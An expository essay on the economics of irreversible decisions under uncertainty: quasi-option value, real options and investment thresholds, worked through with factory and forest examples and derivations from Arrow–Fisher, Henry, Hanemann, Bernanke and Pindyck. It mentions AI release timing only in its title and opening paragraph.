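# The Value of Waiting Before Irreversible Choices: Quasi-Option Value, Real Options and the Timing of Advanced AI

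## Choices that cannot be undone, and information still to come

The value of waiting is what a decision-maker can expect to gain by postponing an irreversible choice until they know more about its consequences. A choice is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can do so only with substantial expense or effort. Examples include flooding a valley for a dam, hunting a species to extinction, and building a steelworks that no other industry could use. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, asked how a government should weigh a wild area against a project that would destroy it. Economists studying corporate investment, whose work Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, asked when a firm should put money into a plant that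 it could not resell. Both groups concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves irreversible choices too readily. The same question now applies to advanced AI, since developers may find some systems hard to recall after release.

### Net present value and its hidden assumption

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis combines expected values with discounting. An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of $150 or $50 has an expected value of $100. Discounting converts a future sum into its worth today. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now, because $100 in the bank would grow to $110 by then. The net present value (NPV) of acting now is the expected benefits minus the expected costs, both discounted to today and measured against never acting. The textbook rule is to act if the NPV is positive.

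Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used a simple factory example to show where this rule goes wrong. The factory costs $800, can be built instantly, and makes one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the firm considers only averages because its owners can spread the risk over other holdings. The expected price is $100 in every year, so all sales are worth $1,100 today, the NPV is $300, and the firm should build under the textbook rule.

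Suppose instead that the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen. Half the time it spends nothing and earns nothing. The other half, it pays $800 a year from now for a factory worth $1,650 then. Halving the $850 gain and discounting it by a year gives about $386. Even though the firm gives up a year's sales, it is on average $86 better off than if it had built at once.

The first calculation contained no mistake, but it compared building today only with never building and left out building next year. Pindyck points out that if the firm's only choice were "today or never", it should build today and the rule would be correct. A firm may face that choice when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. When the firm can wait, the rule still assumes that it cannot, and most people who apply the rule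 never state that assumption.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses V(1) for the value of acting in the first of two periods and V(0) for the value of not acting in it. A decision-maker who treats the choice as now or never (superscript *n*) computes NPV = Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0). One who expects to learn something before the second period (superscript *l*) should act now only if Vˡ(1) exceeds Vˡ(0). An irreversible act leaves nothing to decide later, so Vˡ(1) equals Vⁿ(1), and expecting to learn changes only the value of not acting. For the widget firm, the value of not acting is zero if it will never build, and $386 if it can decide after seeing next year's price.

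### Why waiting has a value

The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis ties the gain from delay to three conditions: the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to undo, and the decision-maker will learn something before the later decision. Changing the widget example shows what happens when one condition is missing.

- Without uncertainty, the price stays at $100 for sure, and a firm that waits merely collects its $300 a year late, when it is worth $273 in today's money.
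- Without learning, the price still jumps but the firm must settle whether to build before it sees which way, so the expected price remains $100 and waiting is again worth $273.
- Without irreversibility, the firm can sell the factory back for the full $800 next year, so it builds now, takes the first year's $100, sells if the price falls, and expects $414 against the $386 from waiting.

In each of these variations, waiting is worth $27 less than building now. The firm gives up $100 of first-year sales and saves $73, in today's money, by paying the $800 a year later. This is least obvious in the resale case, where the firm can use the news about the price without waiting, although the news is still just as useful.

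Uncertainty and the prospect of news do not justify waiting if the news could not change the decision. If next year's price were $120 or $80 instead of $150 or $50, the average would be the same, but the factory would be worth $880 even at the lower price, which is more than it costs. The firm would build after either announcement, so it would gain nothing by waiting to hear it. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) gives the general version in a model of resource extraction, where the prospect of better information leads to more caution only if some of the possible messages are good news and others bad. The OECD chapter notes that ignorance gives no reason to delay either if time will not reduce it.

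The value of information is how much more a decision-maker can expect by choosing after the news than by choosing without it. It is never negative for someone free to disregard the news, and it is zero if no possible message would alter the choice. For a widget firm that has already decided to wait, seeing the price first raises the expected value from $273 to $386, a gain of about $114 when calculated from unrounded figures. For such cases, Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the rule of investing only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring costs $27, less than the information is worth, so the firm should wait.

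### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

Physical loss is the clearest kind of irreversibility. Nobody can bring back an extinct species, and a felled old forest is nearly as hard to restore. A new forest may grow on the site and look much the same, but according to the OECD chapter, its ecology will differ.

The investment literature focuses on irreversibility that comes from sunk costs. A steel plant can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner could sell the plant to another steel company, but that company faces the same fall in demand and will pay less for it. Pindyck counts most spending on marketing and advertising as sunk too, because it is useful to only one firm. Even vans, computers and office furniture, which any business could use, sell for well below their purchase price when nearly new, because buyers cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

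A choice can also become irreversible through entrenchment, when people and institutions adapt to it until reversing it would be too expensive or disruptive. After a city opens a motorway, firms move their warehouses to the junctions, families buy houses that depend on the road, and the council plans its schools around them. Twenty years later, closing the motorway would still be simple to carry out, but hardly any council would do it. Some of Pindyck's examples are similar, such as capital controls that stop foreign investors from selling up, or the cost of hiring, training and dismissing staff. Unlike a sunk cost, entrenchment grows over time. The steelmaker's money is gone on the day the plant opens, but the motorway is fairly easy to close in its first month and gets harder to close every year. Much of the burden of reversal also falls on people who had no part in the original decision.

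Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Graham-Tomasi calls a position perfectly irreversible if nothing the decision-maker can do will change how things develop from there. For less extreme cases, he adopts an existing ranking in which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, it leaves a larger set of positions within reach. Irreversibility also depends on the time span considered. An overfished stock may recover, but no faster than the fish can breed, so a mistake may be permanent for one generation of fishermen but not for a later one.

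Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, measure reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the share of its outlay that a firm recovers when it closes a project. They cite estimates of 0.87 for American manufacturing and 0.28 for aerospace, whose equipment has few other uses. In their model, a firm can open and close a project as often as it likes while the price of its product drifts at random. At exactly 1, the firm is in effect renting its capital, so it compares current revenue with the current cost of tying up the money, and uncertainty about the future does not affect when it opens. Davis and Cairns conclude that the net present value (NPV) rule is right only for now-or-never investments, and not for reversible ones as well, as Dixit and Pindyck claimed and many have repeated.

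They also found that a small departure from 1 has a large effect. In their numerical example, when the recoverable share falls from 100 to 98 per cent, the price at which the firm should open rises by a fifth and the price at which it should close falls by a fifth. The example assumes a project with no operating costs, and the size of the effect will vary with the assumed values. A small loss matters less in the widget factory example, where building at once would be at least as good as waiting if the firm could recover at least $740 of its $800, or 92.5 per cent. The degree of irreversibility needed to justify delay thus depends on what the delay costs.

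### Three meanings of "option value"

Economists have used the phrase "option value" for different things, and the oldest use has little to do with learning. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace it to a 1964 article by Burton Weisbrod. Weisbrod imagined a private park with a unique attraction, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money. Closing the park could nevertheless be inefficient, because other people who might visit one day would pay to keep that possibility open, whether or not they ever went, and the owner has no way to charge them.

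A long dispute followed over whether this was a new kind of value. Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the amount by which a thing is worth more to its buyer than the price paid. Lindsay replied that it was closer to an insurance premium. Option value in this sense came to mean the most a person would pay now for assured access, minus the surplus they can expect from using it. Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, concluded that this difference is never negative. Schmalensee argued a year later that it can have either sign, and Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, tried to reconcile the two results. Option value can be negative because someone who pays for access and then has no wish to visit has lost the money, so buying the option can add to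 a person's risks as well as reduce them.

This older option value exists only because people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The two later concepts don't depend on risk aversion, as the widget example shows, because the firm considered only averages.

Quasi-option value (QOV), a concept that grew out of work on wild land by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, is the gain from expecting to learn before the later decision, given that one does not commit now. For the widget firm it is the $114 already worked out. In the investment literature, a real option is the right, without the obligation, to invest or take another real-world action later. It is measured by the Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV), which is the value of choosing between acting now and acting later with learning, minus the value of choosing between acting now and never acting.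 For the widget firm that is $386 less $300, or $86. The DPOV is smaller than the QOV because it allows for the $27 that the firm loses by delay. Traeger also defines the simple option value (SOV), the value of being able to act later even if nothing new is learned, which is $273 for the widget firm.

The OECD chapter ends by treating QOV and the real-options measure as the same, although one of its notes cites Traeger's distinction between them. The difference matters in practice. Suppose the widget factory costs $600 instead of $800. Building now is then worth $500 and waiting $477, so the firm should build. But the QOV is positive, at about $23, because a firm that waited would benefit from seeing the price. A positive DPOV is by itself a reason to postpone, but a positive QOV justifies postponing only if it outweighs what the delay costs.

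Every dollar figure above assumes that the odds are known to be even. Ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), is uncertainty for which nobody can rely on a single probability. For example, no one can state the odds of an abrupt and catastrophic change in the climate as confidently as the odds on a fair die. According to the OECD chapter, delay can be worthwhile even under ambiguity, provided that it brings better information about the probabilities.

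## How expecting to learn favours holding back: the Arrow–Fisher and Henry result

The widget firm gained by waiting because of the particular prices in that example. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, showed more generally that if a choice is all-or-nothing and permanent, and news about it will arrive whatever the planner does, expecting the news can strengthen the case for holding back but never weaken it. This holds even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

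### The two papers of 1974

Arrow and Fisher opened *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain phenomenon as if it were certain. They asked how accounting for uncertainty changes a planner's decisions. Their planner has a tract of wild land and decides how much of it to develop, permanently, in each of two periods. The planner knows the present benefits of developing and of preserving the land, but learns the future benefits only just before the second decision. Arrow and Fisher concluded that this kind of uncertainty can lower the net benefits of developing now, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict development to some extent.

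Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explained two assumptions behind the result. The first is that the planner learns just as much whether or not the land is developed. The main unknown is usually the future value of the wild land, which might come from a medicine found in one of its species, and scientists would discover this by studying the species, not by clearing its habitat. The second is that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed. If one hectare is worth developing, then so are all the others, so the planner develops either the whole tract or none of it.

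Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He treated a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces the choices available later. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, and called this the "irreversibility effect".

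Arrow and Fisher called the value of staying free to choose quasi-option value, to distinguish it from the older idea of option value that came from Weisbrod's park example. Henry called it just option value, as in the title of his other 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Neither result depends on risk aversion, and neither did the widget example. Fisher and Hanemann add that the benefits can be measured in money or in utility, the measure of well-being that economists use to represent attitudes to risk, so the result also covers risk-averse planners.

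### A forest worth 0 or 30

Suppose a government owns a forest that it could clear for a motorway. The motorway would yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods. If kept, the forest would yield 4 in the first period and either 0 or 30 in the second, with equal odds, depending on whether its plants turn out to be useful. For simplicity, future benefits count as much as present ones.

First, suppose the government will learn nothing before the second period. Building the motorway now gives 10 + 10 = 20. Preserving the forest now gives 4, and in the second period the government would keep the forest, worth 15 on average, rather than build a motorway worth 10. That totals 19, so building now is better.

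Now suppose the government will learn what the forest is worth before the second period. If it is worth 30, the government keeps it. If it is worth 0, the government builds the motorway and gets 10. The average of 30 and 10 is 20, and adding the 4 from the first period gives 24. Preserving now is therefore better than building now, which gives 20. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of preserving with this information minus the value of preserving without it, which is 24 − 19 = 5.

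A government that preserved the forest and learned nothing would keep it in the second period. Half the time, it would then have a worthless forest when it could have had a motorway worth 10. The news prevents this mistake, for an expected gain of half of 10, or 5. The whole QOV in this example therefore comes from the chance of learning that the forest is worthless. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* similarly argues that the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more tropical rainforest now, even though the research may find that it is worth less than people think. The government need not expect the news to favour the forest, because it can act on either answer while the forest is still standing.

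Without news, a government that has waited could make either of two mistakes. Keeping a worthless forest loses it 5 on average, and building over a valuable one loses it 10 on average (half of the 20 by which keeping the forest would have been better). The government chooses the course with the smaller expected loss, and the news saves it that loss, so QOV always equals the smaller of the two. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives the same result in financial terms, with QOV equal to the smaller of the values of a call (a right to buy at a fixed price) and a put (a right to sell at one).

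The gain also depends on how far apart the possible outcomes are. If the forest will be worth 5 or 25, its average value is still 15, but the QOV falls to 2.5. If it will be worth 10 or 20, the QOV is zero, because the news cannot change the decision.

The reliability of the information matters too. Arrow and Fisher's planner learns the truth for certain, which Graham-Tomasi describes as an extreme case. Suppose instead that the government commissions a study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. After a favourable report the forest is worth 24 on average, and the government keeps it. After an unfavourable report it is worth 6, and the government builds. Waiting is then worth 21, still more than the 20 from building at once, and the QOV is 2. If the study is right only 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 19.5, so the government should build at once, although the QOV is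 still positive at 0.5.

### Why the gain from learning is never negative

Hanemann found a simple way to show that the result does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let P₁ and D₁ be the first-period benefits of preserving and developing, and P₂ and D₂ the uncertain second-period benefits. E[ ] means the average over everything that might happen, and max( ) means the larger of two quantities. As before, V(0) is the value of not acting in the first period, V(1) is the value of acting, and the superscript *l* marks a planner who expects to learn. Traeger uses the superscript *p* for a planner who can postpone the choice but will learn nothing in the meantime. The values are:

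- preserving now, with learning: Vˡ(0) = P₁ + E[max(P₂, D₂)]
- preserving now, without learning: Vᵖ(0) = P₁ + max(E[P₂], E[D₂])
- developing now, with or without learning: V(1) = D₁ + E[D₂]

The first two lines differ only in the order of the steps. A planner who will learn chooses the better use of the land in each possible case, and the average comes afterwards. A planner who will not learn has to take the averages first and then choose between them. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the quasi-option value:

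QOV = E[max(P₂, D₂)] − max(E[P₂], E[D₂]) ≥ 0

This cannot be negative because, in every possible case, the larger benefit is at least as great as each of P₂ and D₂. Its average is therefore at least as great as each of E[P₂] and E[D₂], and so at least as great as the larger of them.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function is at least as great as the function of the average. A function is convex if its graph never bends downwards. In the forest example, the graph of max(P₂, 10) is flat until P₂ reaches 10 and then rises one for one. The function is 10 when the forest is worth 0 and 30 when it is worth 30, so its average is 20. At the average forest value of 15, the function is 15. The QOV is the difference, 5.

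Expecting to learn more adds the quasi-option value to the value of preserving the land and adds nothing to the value of developing it. Planners who would preserve the land anyway will still do so, and some who would have developed it will hold back.

By the same formulas, a planner who expects to learn does better to develop now only if the extra first-period benefit, D₁ − P₁, exceeds the average loss from having developed land that turns out to be worth more preserved. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this as the expected loss in the cases where the planner would reverse the decision if that were possible. For the forest, the extra benefit is 6 and the expected loss is half of 20, or 10, so preserving is better by 4.

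### What averages leave out

Replacing uncertain quantities with their averages is an easy mistake to make. Fisher writes that this may seem irrational, but "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done it.

The shortcut values the motorway correctly, because the government cannot respond to anything it learns after building. But it values the forest's second period at 15 instead of 20, because it leaves out the government's ability to build if the forest proves worthless. Since the shortcut undervalues only the choice that can still be changed, a government that appraises many projects this way will approve too many irreversible ones.

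With the forest's figures as given, an analyst using averages would approve any motorway whose first-period benefit is above 9, but the right threshold is 14. The shortcut therefore leads to the wrong decision only for motorways with a first-period benefit between 9 and 14. The difference of 5 between the thresholds is the QOV.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the calculation to a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain area in Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and breeders hoped to use it to produce corn more cheaply. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the area would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. These assumptions gave expected future benefits of $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111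 billion from development.

Although the averages favoured development by four to one, the QOV was $0.328 billion. On these figures, the government should develop the area only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner using averages would develop it for any excess. Fisher and Hanemann assumed the probabilities rather than estimating them, and admitted to "cheating", since the plant had already been found. The example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence of how large the QOV of real wild land is.

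### A conditional value of information

During the 1980s, economists disagreed about what QOV was, though few doubted the basic result. Graham-Tomasi reviewed the competing definitions. Arrow and Fisher had described it as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Krutilla and Fisher, in 1975, treated it as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge on development that would lead a planner who ignores future news to the right decision. In the forest example, a charge of 5 would cut the value of building from 20 to 15, so the planner would prefer the forest, at 19, by the correct margin of 4. Conrad, in 1980, identified QOV with the ordinary value of information.

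Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, argued that QOV and the value of information are related but distinct. QOV is a conditional value of information because it measures what the news is worth to someone who has not developed the land. The value of information in the whole problem is what the news is worth to someone still free to develop at once. One calculates it by comparing the best plan with the news to the best plan without it.

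The table varies only the first-period benefit of the motorway in the forest example. In every row, preserving now is worth 19 without news and 24 with it, so the QOV is 5.

| First-period benefit of motorway | Value of building now | Best choice without news | Best choice with news | QOV | Value of information in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | Preserve | Preserve | 5 | 24 − 19 = 5 |
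| 10 | 20 | Build | Preserve | 5 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| 16 | 26 | Build | Build | 5 | 26 − 26 = 0 |

The two values are equal in the first row, where the government preserves the forest anyway. According to Graham-Tomasi, Conrad implicitly assumed this situation, which is why his numerical example seemed to show that they were the same thing. In the last row, the government builds whatever it expects to learn, so it would pay nothing for the news. If a law prevented it from building in the first period, it would pay up to 5. Fisher and Hanemann suggested measuring QOV in a similar way, by asking a planner how much information about future benefits would be worth, assuming the planner does not develop now.

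Fisher and Hanemann concluded that QOV is always at least as large as the value of information in the whole problem. News raises the value of preserving by the QOV and leaves the value of building unchanged, so the better of the two values cannot rise by more than the QOV. The 2015 finance paper rejects this bound, arguing that the value of information can be larger. But it measures the value of information against a choice between acting now and never acting, which turns it into the Dixit–Pindyck option value. That comparison leaves out the plan of building later without any news, so it attributes to information the benefit of merely being able to build later. The bound holds when the value of information is measured against the best plan without news.

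Hanemann also warned that some of these conclusions change when a planner can develop any share of the land instead of just all or none. Graham-Tomasi therefore wanted separate terms, "quasi-option tax" for the shadow charge and QOV for the change in total value.

### Why a positive quasi-option value does not mean "wait"

In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman argued that QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation, which is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of developing now. Freeman was right that preserving can be the worse choice. In the last row of the table, for example, the net benefit of preservation is 24 − 26 = −2, although the QOV is still 5.

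Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had explicitly said an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the planner must then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs. In the first period, a motorway worth 16 brings 12 more than the forest. This gain outweighs the expected loss of 10 from having built over a valuable forest, so the government should build.

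They also agreed with Freeman that QOV is not a separate benefit to estimate and add to the other figures. A calculation that allows for learning already includes it, so adding it would count it twice. In the last row, building is worth 26 and preserving is worth 24, which already includes the QOV of 5. An analyst who added another 5 would get 29 for preserving and wrongly keep the forest. QOV is needed as a correction only when the analyst has used averages and so left learning out.

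Comparing the QOV with the net present value (NPV) can also mislead, because it leaves out the simple option value (SOV). Traeger proves that a planner should act now only if the NPV is greater than the sum of the QOV and the SOV. For the original forest, the NPV of building now rather than never is 20 − 19 = 1. The SOV is zero, because a government that had preserved the forest and learned nothing would not build later. The QOV of 5 alone exceeds the NPV, so the government should wait.

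The firm should wait before building the $800 widget factory, because its QOV of $114 and its SOV add up to $386, which is more than its NPV of $300. Comparing the NPV with the QOV alone would wrongly suggest building at once. For the $600 factory, the QOV and SOV together are less than the NPV, so the firm should build now. A QOV larger than the NPV is therefore enough to justify waiting, but if the QOV is smaller, the planner also needs to know what a delayed project would be worth without any news.

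## Real options: how good an investment must look before one commits

The widget firm should not build its $800 factory today, even though building today has a net present value (NPV) of $300. It should build at once only if the project reaches the investment threshold, the project value or profit flow at which committing now becomes better than waiting. For the factory, this threshold can be found with a few lines of algebra. For projects whose prospects keep changing, economists worked out a formula in the 1980s, and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book brought it to a wide audience.

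### The factory's break-even point

If the factory in the widget example costs I instead of $800, and the prices, odds and interest rate stay the same, building now is worth 1,100 − I. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price rises, which happens half the time, and then pays I for a factory worth $1,650. Waiting is therefore worth ½(1,650 − I)/1.1, or about 750 − 0.455 × I. The two values are equal when I is about $642, as Pindyck calculates. The firm should wait if the factory costs more than that and build at once if it costs less, because the lost year of sales then outweighs the benefit of seeing the price first.

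Under the textbook rule, the factory is worth building at any cost up to $1,100. A firm that can wait should build now only if the factory is worth at least about 1.7 times its cost. The margin also appears if the cost stays at $800 and today's price varies. Suppose the price will either rise or fall by half next year. The textbook threshold for building is a widget price of $73, but the right one is about $125. If today's price is $100, the firm should build at once only if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent.

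Pindyck explains the margin by treating the chance to build as an asset. Before it builds, the firm holds a right worth $386. Building uses up that right, so the full cost is $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. Firms get such rights from patents, land or mineral deposits, or from skills and a reputation that let them do what others cannot. Pindyck writes that these rights make up a substantial part of most firms' market value.

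A right of this kind resembles a call option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. Economists can therefore value the right to build as traders value options, by combining it with a bet that cancels its risk. The holder of the right sells 8.5 widgets short, which means selling borrowed widgets and buying replacements later. If the price rises to $150, the right is worth $850 and the widgets cost $1,275 to replace. If the price falls to $50, the right is worthless and the widgets cost $425 to replace. The combination is worth minus $425 in either case, so it carries no risk and must earn the same 10 per cent as money in the bank. After allowing for the $85 cost of keeping the short sale open for the year, this condition holds only if the right is worth $386, the same value as before.

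Hedging does not remove the reason to wait. A firm that built today could sell widgets short to protect itself against a fall in price, but the factory would still be worth $1,100 on average and the NPV would still be $300.

### Why only the bad news counts

The price that the firm hopes for has no effect on whether it should build now or wait. To see this, let P be today's price, G next year's price if the news is good, B the price if it is bad, q the chance of good news and r the interest rate. A price of G every year from next year onwards is worth G/r today. The two plans are then worth:

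- building now: P + qG/r + (1 − q)B/r − I
- waiting, and building only after good news: qG/r − qI/(1 + r)

The term qG/r appears in both lines, because the firm collects the good price from next year onwards under either plan. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it, so building now is better if

P + (1 − q)B/r > I − qI/(1 + r)

For the $800 factory, the left side is 100 + 250 = 350 and the right side is 800 − 364 = 436. Building now falls short by $86, as before. The same condition can take a form that is easier to interpret:

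P − rI/(1 + r) > (1 − q) × [I/(1 + r) − B/r]

The left side is the cost of delay, $27 for the $800 factory. The right side is the chance of bad news multiplied by the loss from owning a factory that is then worth less than it cost. In today's money that is half of $227, or $114. This is Bernanke's rule for when to invest, with the value of the information written as the chance that the investment will turn out to be a mistake multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

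In 1983, Bernanke published what became known as the "bad news principle". According to Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, the principle is that for a given current return, only the severity of the possible bad news affects an investor's willingness to commit now.

Bernanke observed that this principle makes it easy to construct pairs of investments in which an investor should make the one with a small NPV and defer the one with an enormous NPV. If the good price is $300 instead of $150, the NPV of building now rises from $300 to $1,050, but waiting is worth $1,136, so the firm should still wait. Raising the bad price from $50 to anything above about $67, with the good price still at $150, would be enough to justify building now. If instead the price is certain to fall next year, to either $75 or $70, the NPV of building now is only $25, yet the firm should build at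 once because waiting is worth only $11.

The algebra assumes that the firm would build after good news but not after bad. Good news still affects how much the right to build is worth, and a firm facing a now-or-never choice has to take good news into account.

Bernanke also proved that making the bad outcomes worse or more likely can lead an undecided investor to wait, whatever happens to the good outcomes. This holds even for investors who like risk. Uncertainty gives investors a reason to wait when it will soon diminish. In one of his examples, an investor estimates the chance of a good year from the share of white marbles in an urn, adding a white marble after a good year and a black one after a bad year. If the urn holds 5 white marbles out of 10, one more white marble raises the estimate from 50 to about 55 per cent. If it holds 500 out of 1,000, the estimate barely moves. If two investors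 have the same estimate, the one with more marbles should invest more, because that investor would learn very little from watching for another year.

Bernanke wanted to explain why investment across a whole economy swings so sharply. He imagined a country that imports energy and faces a new cartel of exporters. Firms can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but cannot convert one into the other. Nobody knows whether the cartel will last. Investment can collapse even though machines seem a better asset than the idle resources firms hold instead, because a firm that waits a year may learn which type to buy. When the cartel's future becomes clear, the postponed spending goes ahead.

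### A project whose value never settles

All the factory's uncertainty ends after one year. Most projects have no such date, and a firm that waits will know more next year but still not know what will happen the year after. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied when to pay for an irreversible project if both its benefits and its cost vary continuously and unpredictably. Pindyck presents a simpler version with a fixed cost I, in which only the project's value V varies. He assumes that V follows geometric Brownian motion:

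dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here dt is a very short interval of time and dV is the change in the project's value during it. The first term is steady growth at an average rate α. The second is a random percentage change. Each dz is an independent random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with variance dt. The volatility σ sets how large the random changes are. If a project is worth $1,000 and has a volatility of 20 per cent and no average growth, it has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between $800 and $1,200 a year later. The spread grows with the square root of time, so it is about twice as wide after four years.

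The firm always knows the project's current value, V, but not its future value. Since only V changes, the best plan is to invest once V reaches some threshold V*.

To find V*, let F(V) be the value of the right to invest when the project is worth V. The right pays no cash while the firm holds it, so its whole return comes from changes in F. Pindyck removes the risk by the same method as in the factory example, and requires that the combined position earn the riskless interest rate r. This gives

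½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

where F′ is the slope of the graph of F, F″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and δ is the payout rate, the part of the project's return that its owner receives as income. A function of the form F = AVᵝ, where A is a constant, satisfies this equation if

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

A second value of β also satisfies the equation, but it is negative and would make the right to a worthless project infinitely valuable. Two further conditions determine A and V*:

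- value matching, F(V*) = V* − I: at the threshold, the right is worth exactly what the firm gains by using it
- smooth pasting, F′(V*) = 1: at the threshold, the graph of F touches the line V − I without a kink

With F = AVᵝ, the second condition gives βAV*ᵝ⁻¹ = 1. Multiplying by V* and using the first condition to replace AV*ᵝ with V* − I gives β(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

V* = I·β/(β − 1)

Because β is always greater than 1, V* is always greater than I. Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent. At a volatility of 20 per cent, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel also found a threshold of twice the cost for reasonable parameter values in their fuller model. At a volatility of 40 per cent, β is about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

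### What smooth pasting means

Value matching holds for any threshold a firm chooses, because a firm that invests always receives V − I. The best threshold is the one that also satisfies smooth pasting. The table uses a project that costs $800 and is worth $1,100 today, with the 4 per cent rates and 20 per cent volatility.

| Project value at which the firm invests | Gain at that moment | Value today of each dollar gained then | Value of the plan today |
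|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 (at once) | $300 | $1.00 | $300 |
| $1,300 | $500 | $0.72 | $358 |
| $1,600 | $800 | $0.47 | $378 |
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $0.30 | $363 |

The third column is (1,100/X)², where X is the chosen threshold. It falls as X rises because the project may take many years to reach a higher value, and may never reach it. With a higher threshold, the firm earns more when it invests but waits longer on average. The best threshold is $1,600, twice the cost.

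With the same figures, a firm that waits a little longer when the project is worth $1,600 gives up $64 a year in income, because the payout is 4 per cent. It saves $32 a year in interest on the unspent $800. It also gains $32 a year, given by the term ½σ²V²F″, from still being able to respond if the project's value falls. The benefits of waiting therefore equal the lost income at this threshold. They are larger than the lost income below the threshold and smaller above it.

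Maoz gives a similar reading of smooth pasting, in a model where profits move up or down by one step each period. Delay forgoes the profits the project would have earned in the meantime but lowers the present value of the entry cost. Maoz shows that the firm should enter if the project would be worth its cost even if profits could never rise above today's level. The widget factory's break-even cost of $642 has the same meaning. It is what the factory would be worth if good news brought only another year at $100, with the same odds of a fall to $50 after that.

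The profit level at which a firm should enter therefore does not depend on changes that affect only very high profits, such as a price ceiling or a tax that applies only well above that level. Such a change makes the project less valuable, but the firm would have collected those high profits whether it entered today or a little later, so losing them does not affect the choice between the two.

### The payout rate and the cost of waiting

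Investors will hold a project only if it offers the return they could get elsewhere at the same risk. That return is the growth in the project's value plus the payout rate δ. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the payout is the rent. Someone who owns only the right to buy the building gains when its value rises but collects no rent, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

Similarly, the holder of a call option on a share that pays no dividend has no reason to buy the share before the option expires, because all of the share's return comes from its price. A firm whose project has a payout rate of zero would never invest, however valuable the project became. If the payout rate is very high, the firm loses so much by waiting that it in effect faces a now-or-never choice, and the ordinary NPV rule applies again. Pindyck notes that δ can also stand for the profits lost as competitors enter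 the market and expand.

The next table gives the threshold as a multiple of the project's cost, calculated from the formula with a 4 per cent interest rate.

| Payout rate | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The top row overstates the effect of uncertainty. When the payout rate is below the interest rate, the project's value tends to grow while its cost stays fixed, so a firm would wait even if it knew the future. Even with no volatility, the threshold at a payout rate of 2 per cent would be twice the cost.

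Pindyck regards volatilities of 20 or 30 per cent as conservative for many projects. If that is right, an NPV only slightly above zero rarely justifies investing in a project that can wait. The exact multiple is less certain, because it depends on payout rates and volatilities that are hard to measure unless the project produces something that people trade, such as copper or oil.

Greater uncertainty makes the right to invest more valuable and makes firms less willing to use it. Pindyck suggests that this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices seemed more uncertain than before.

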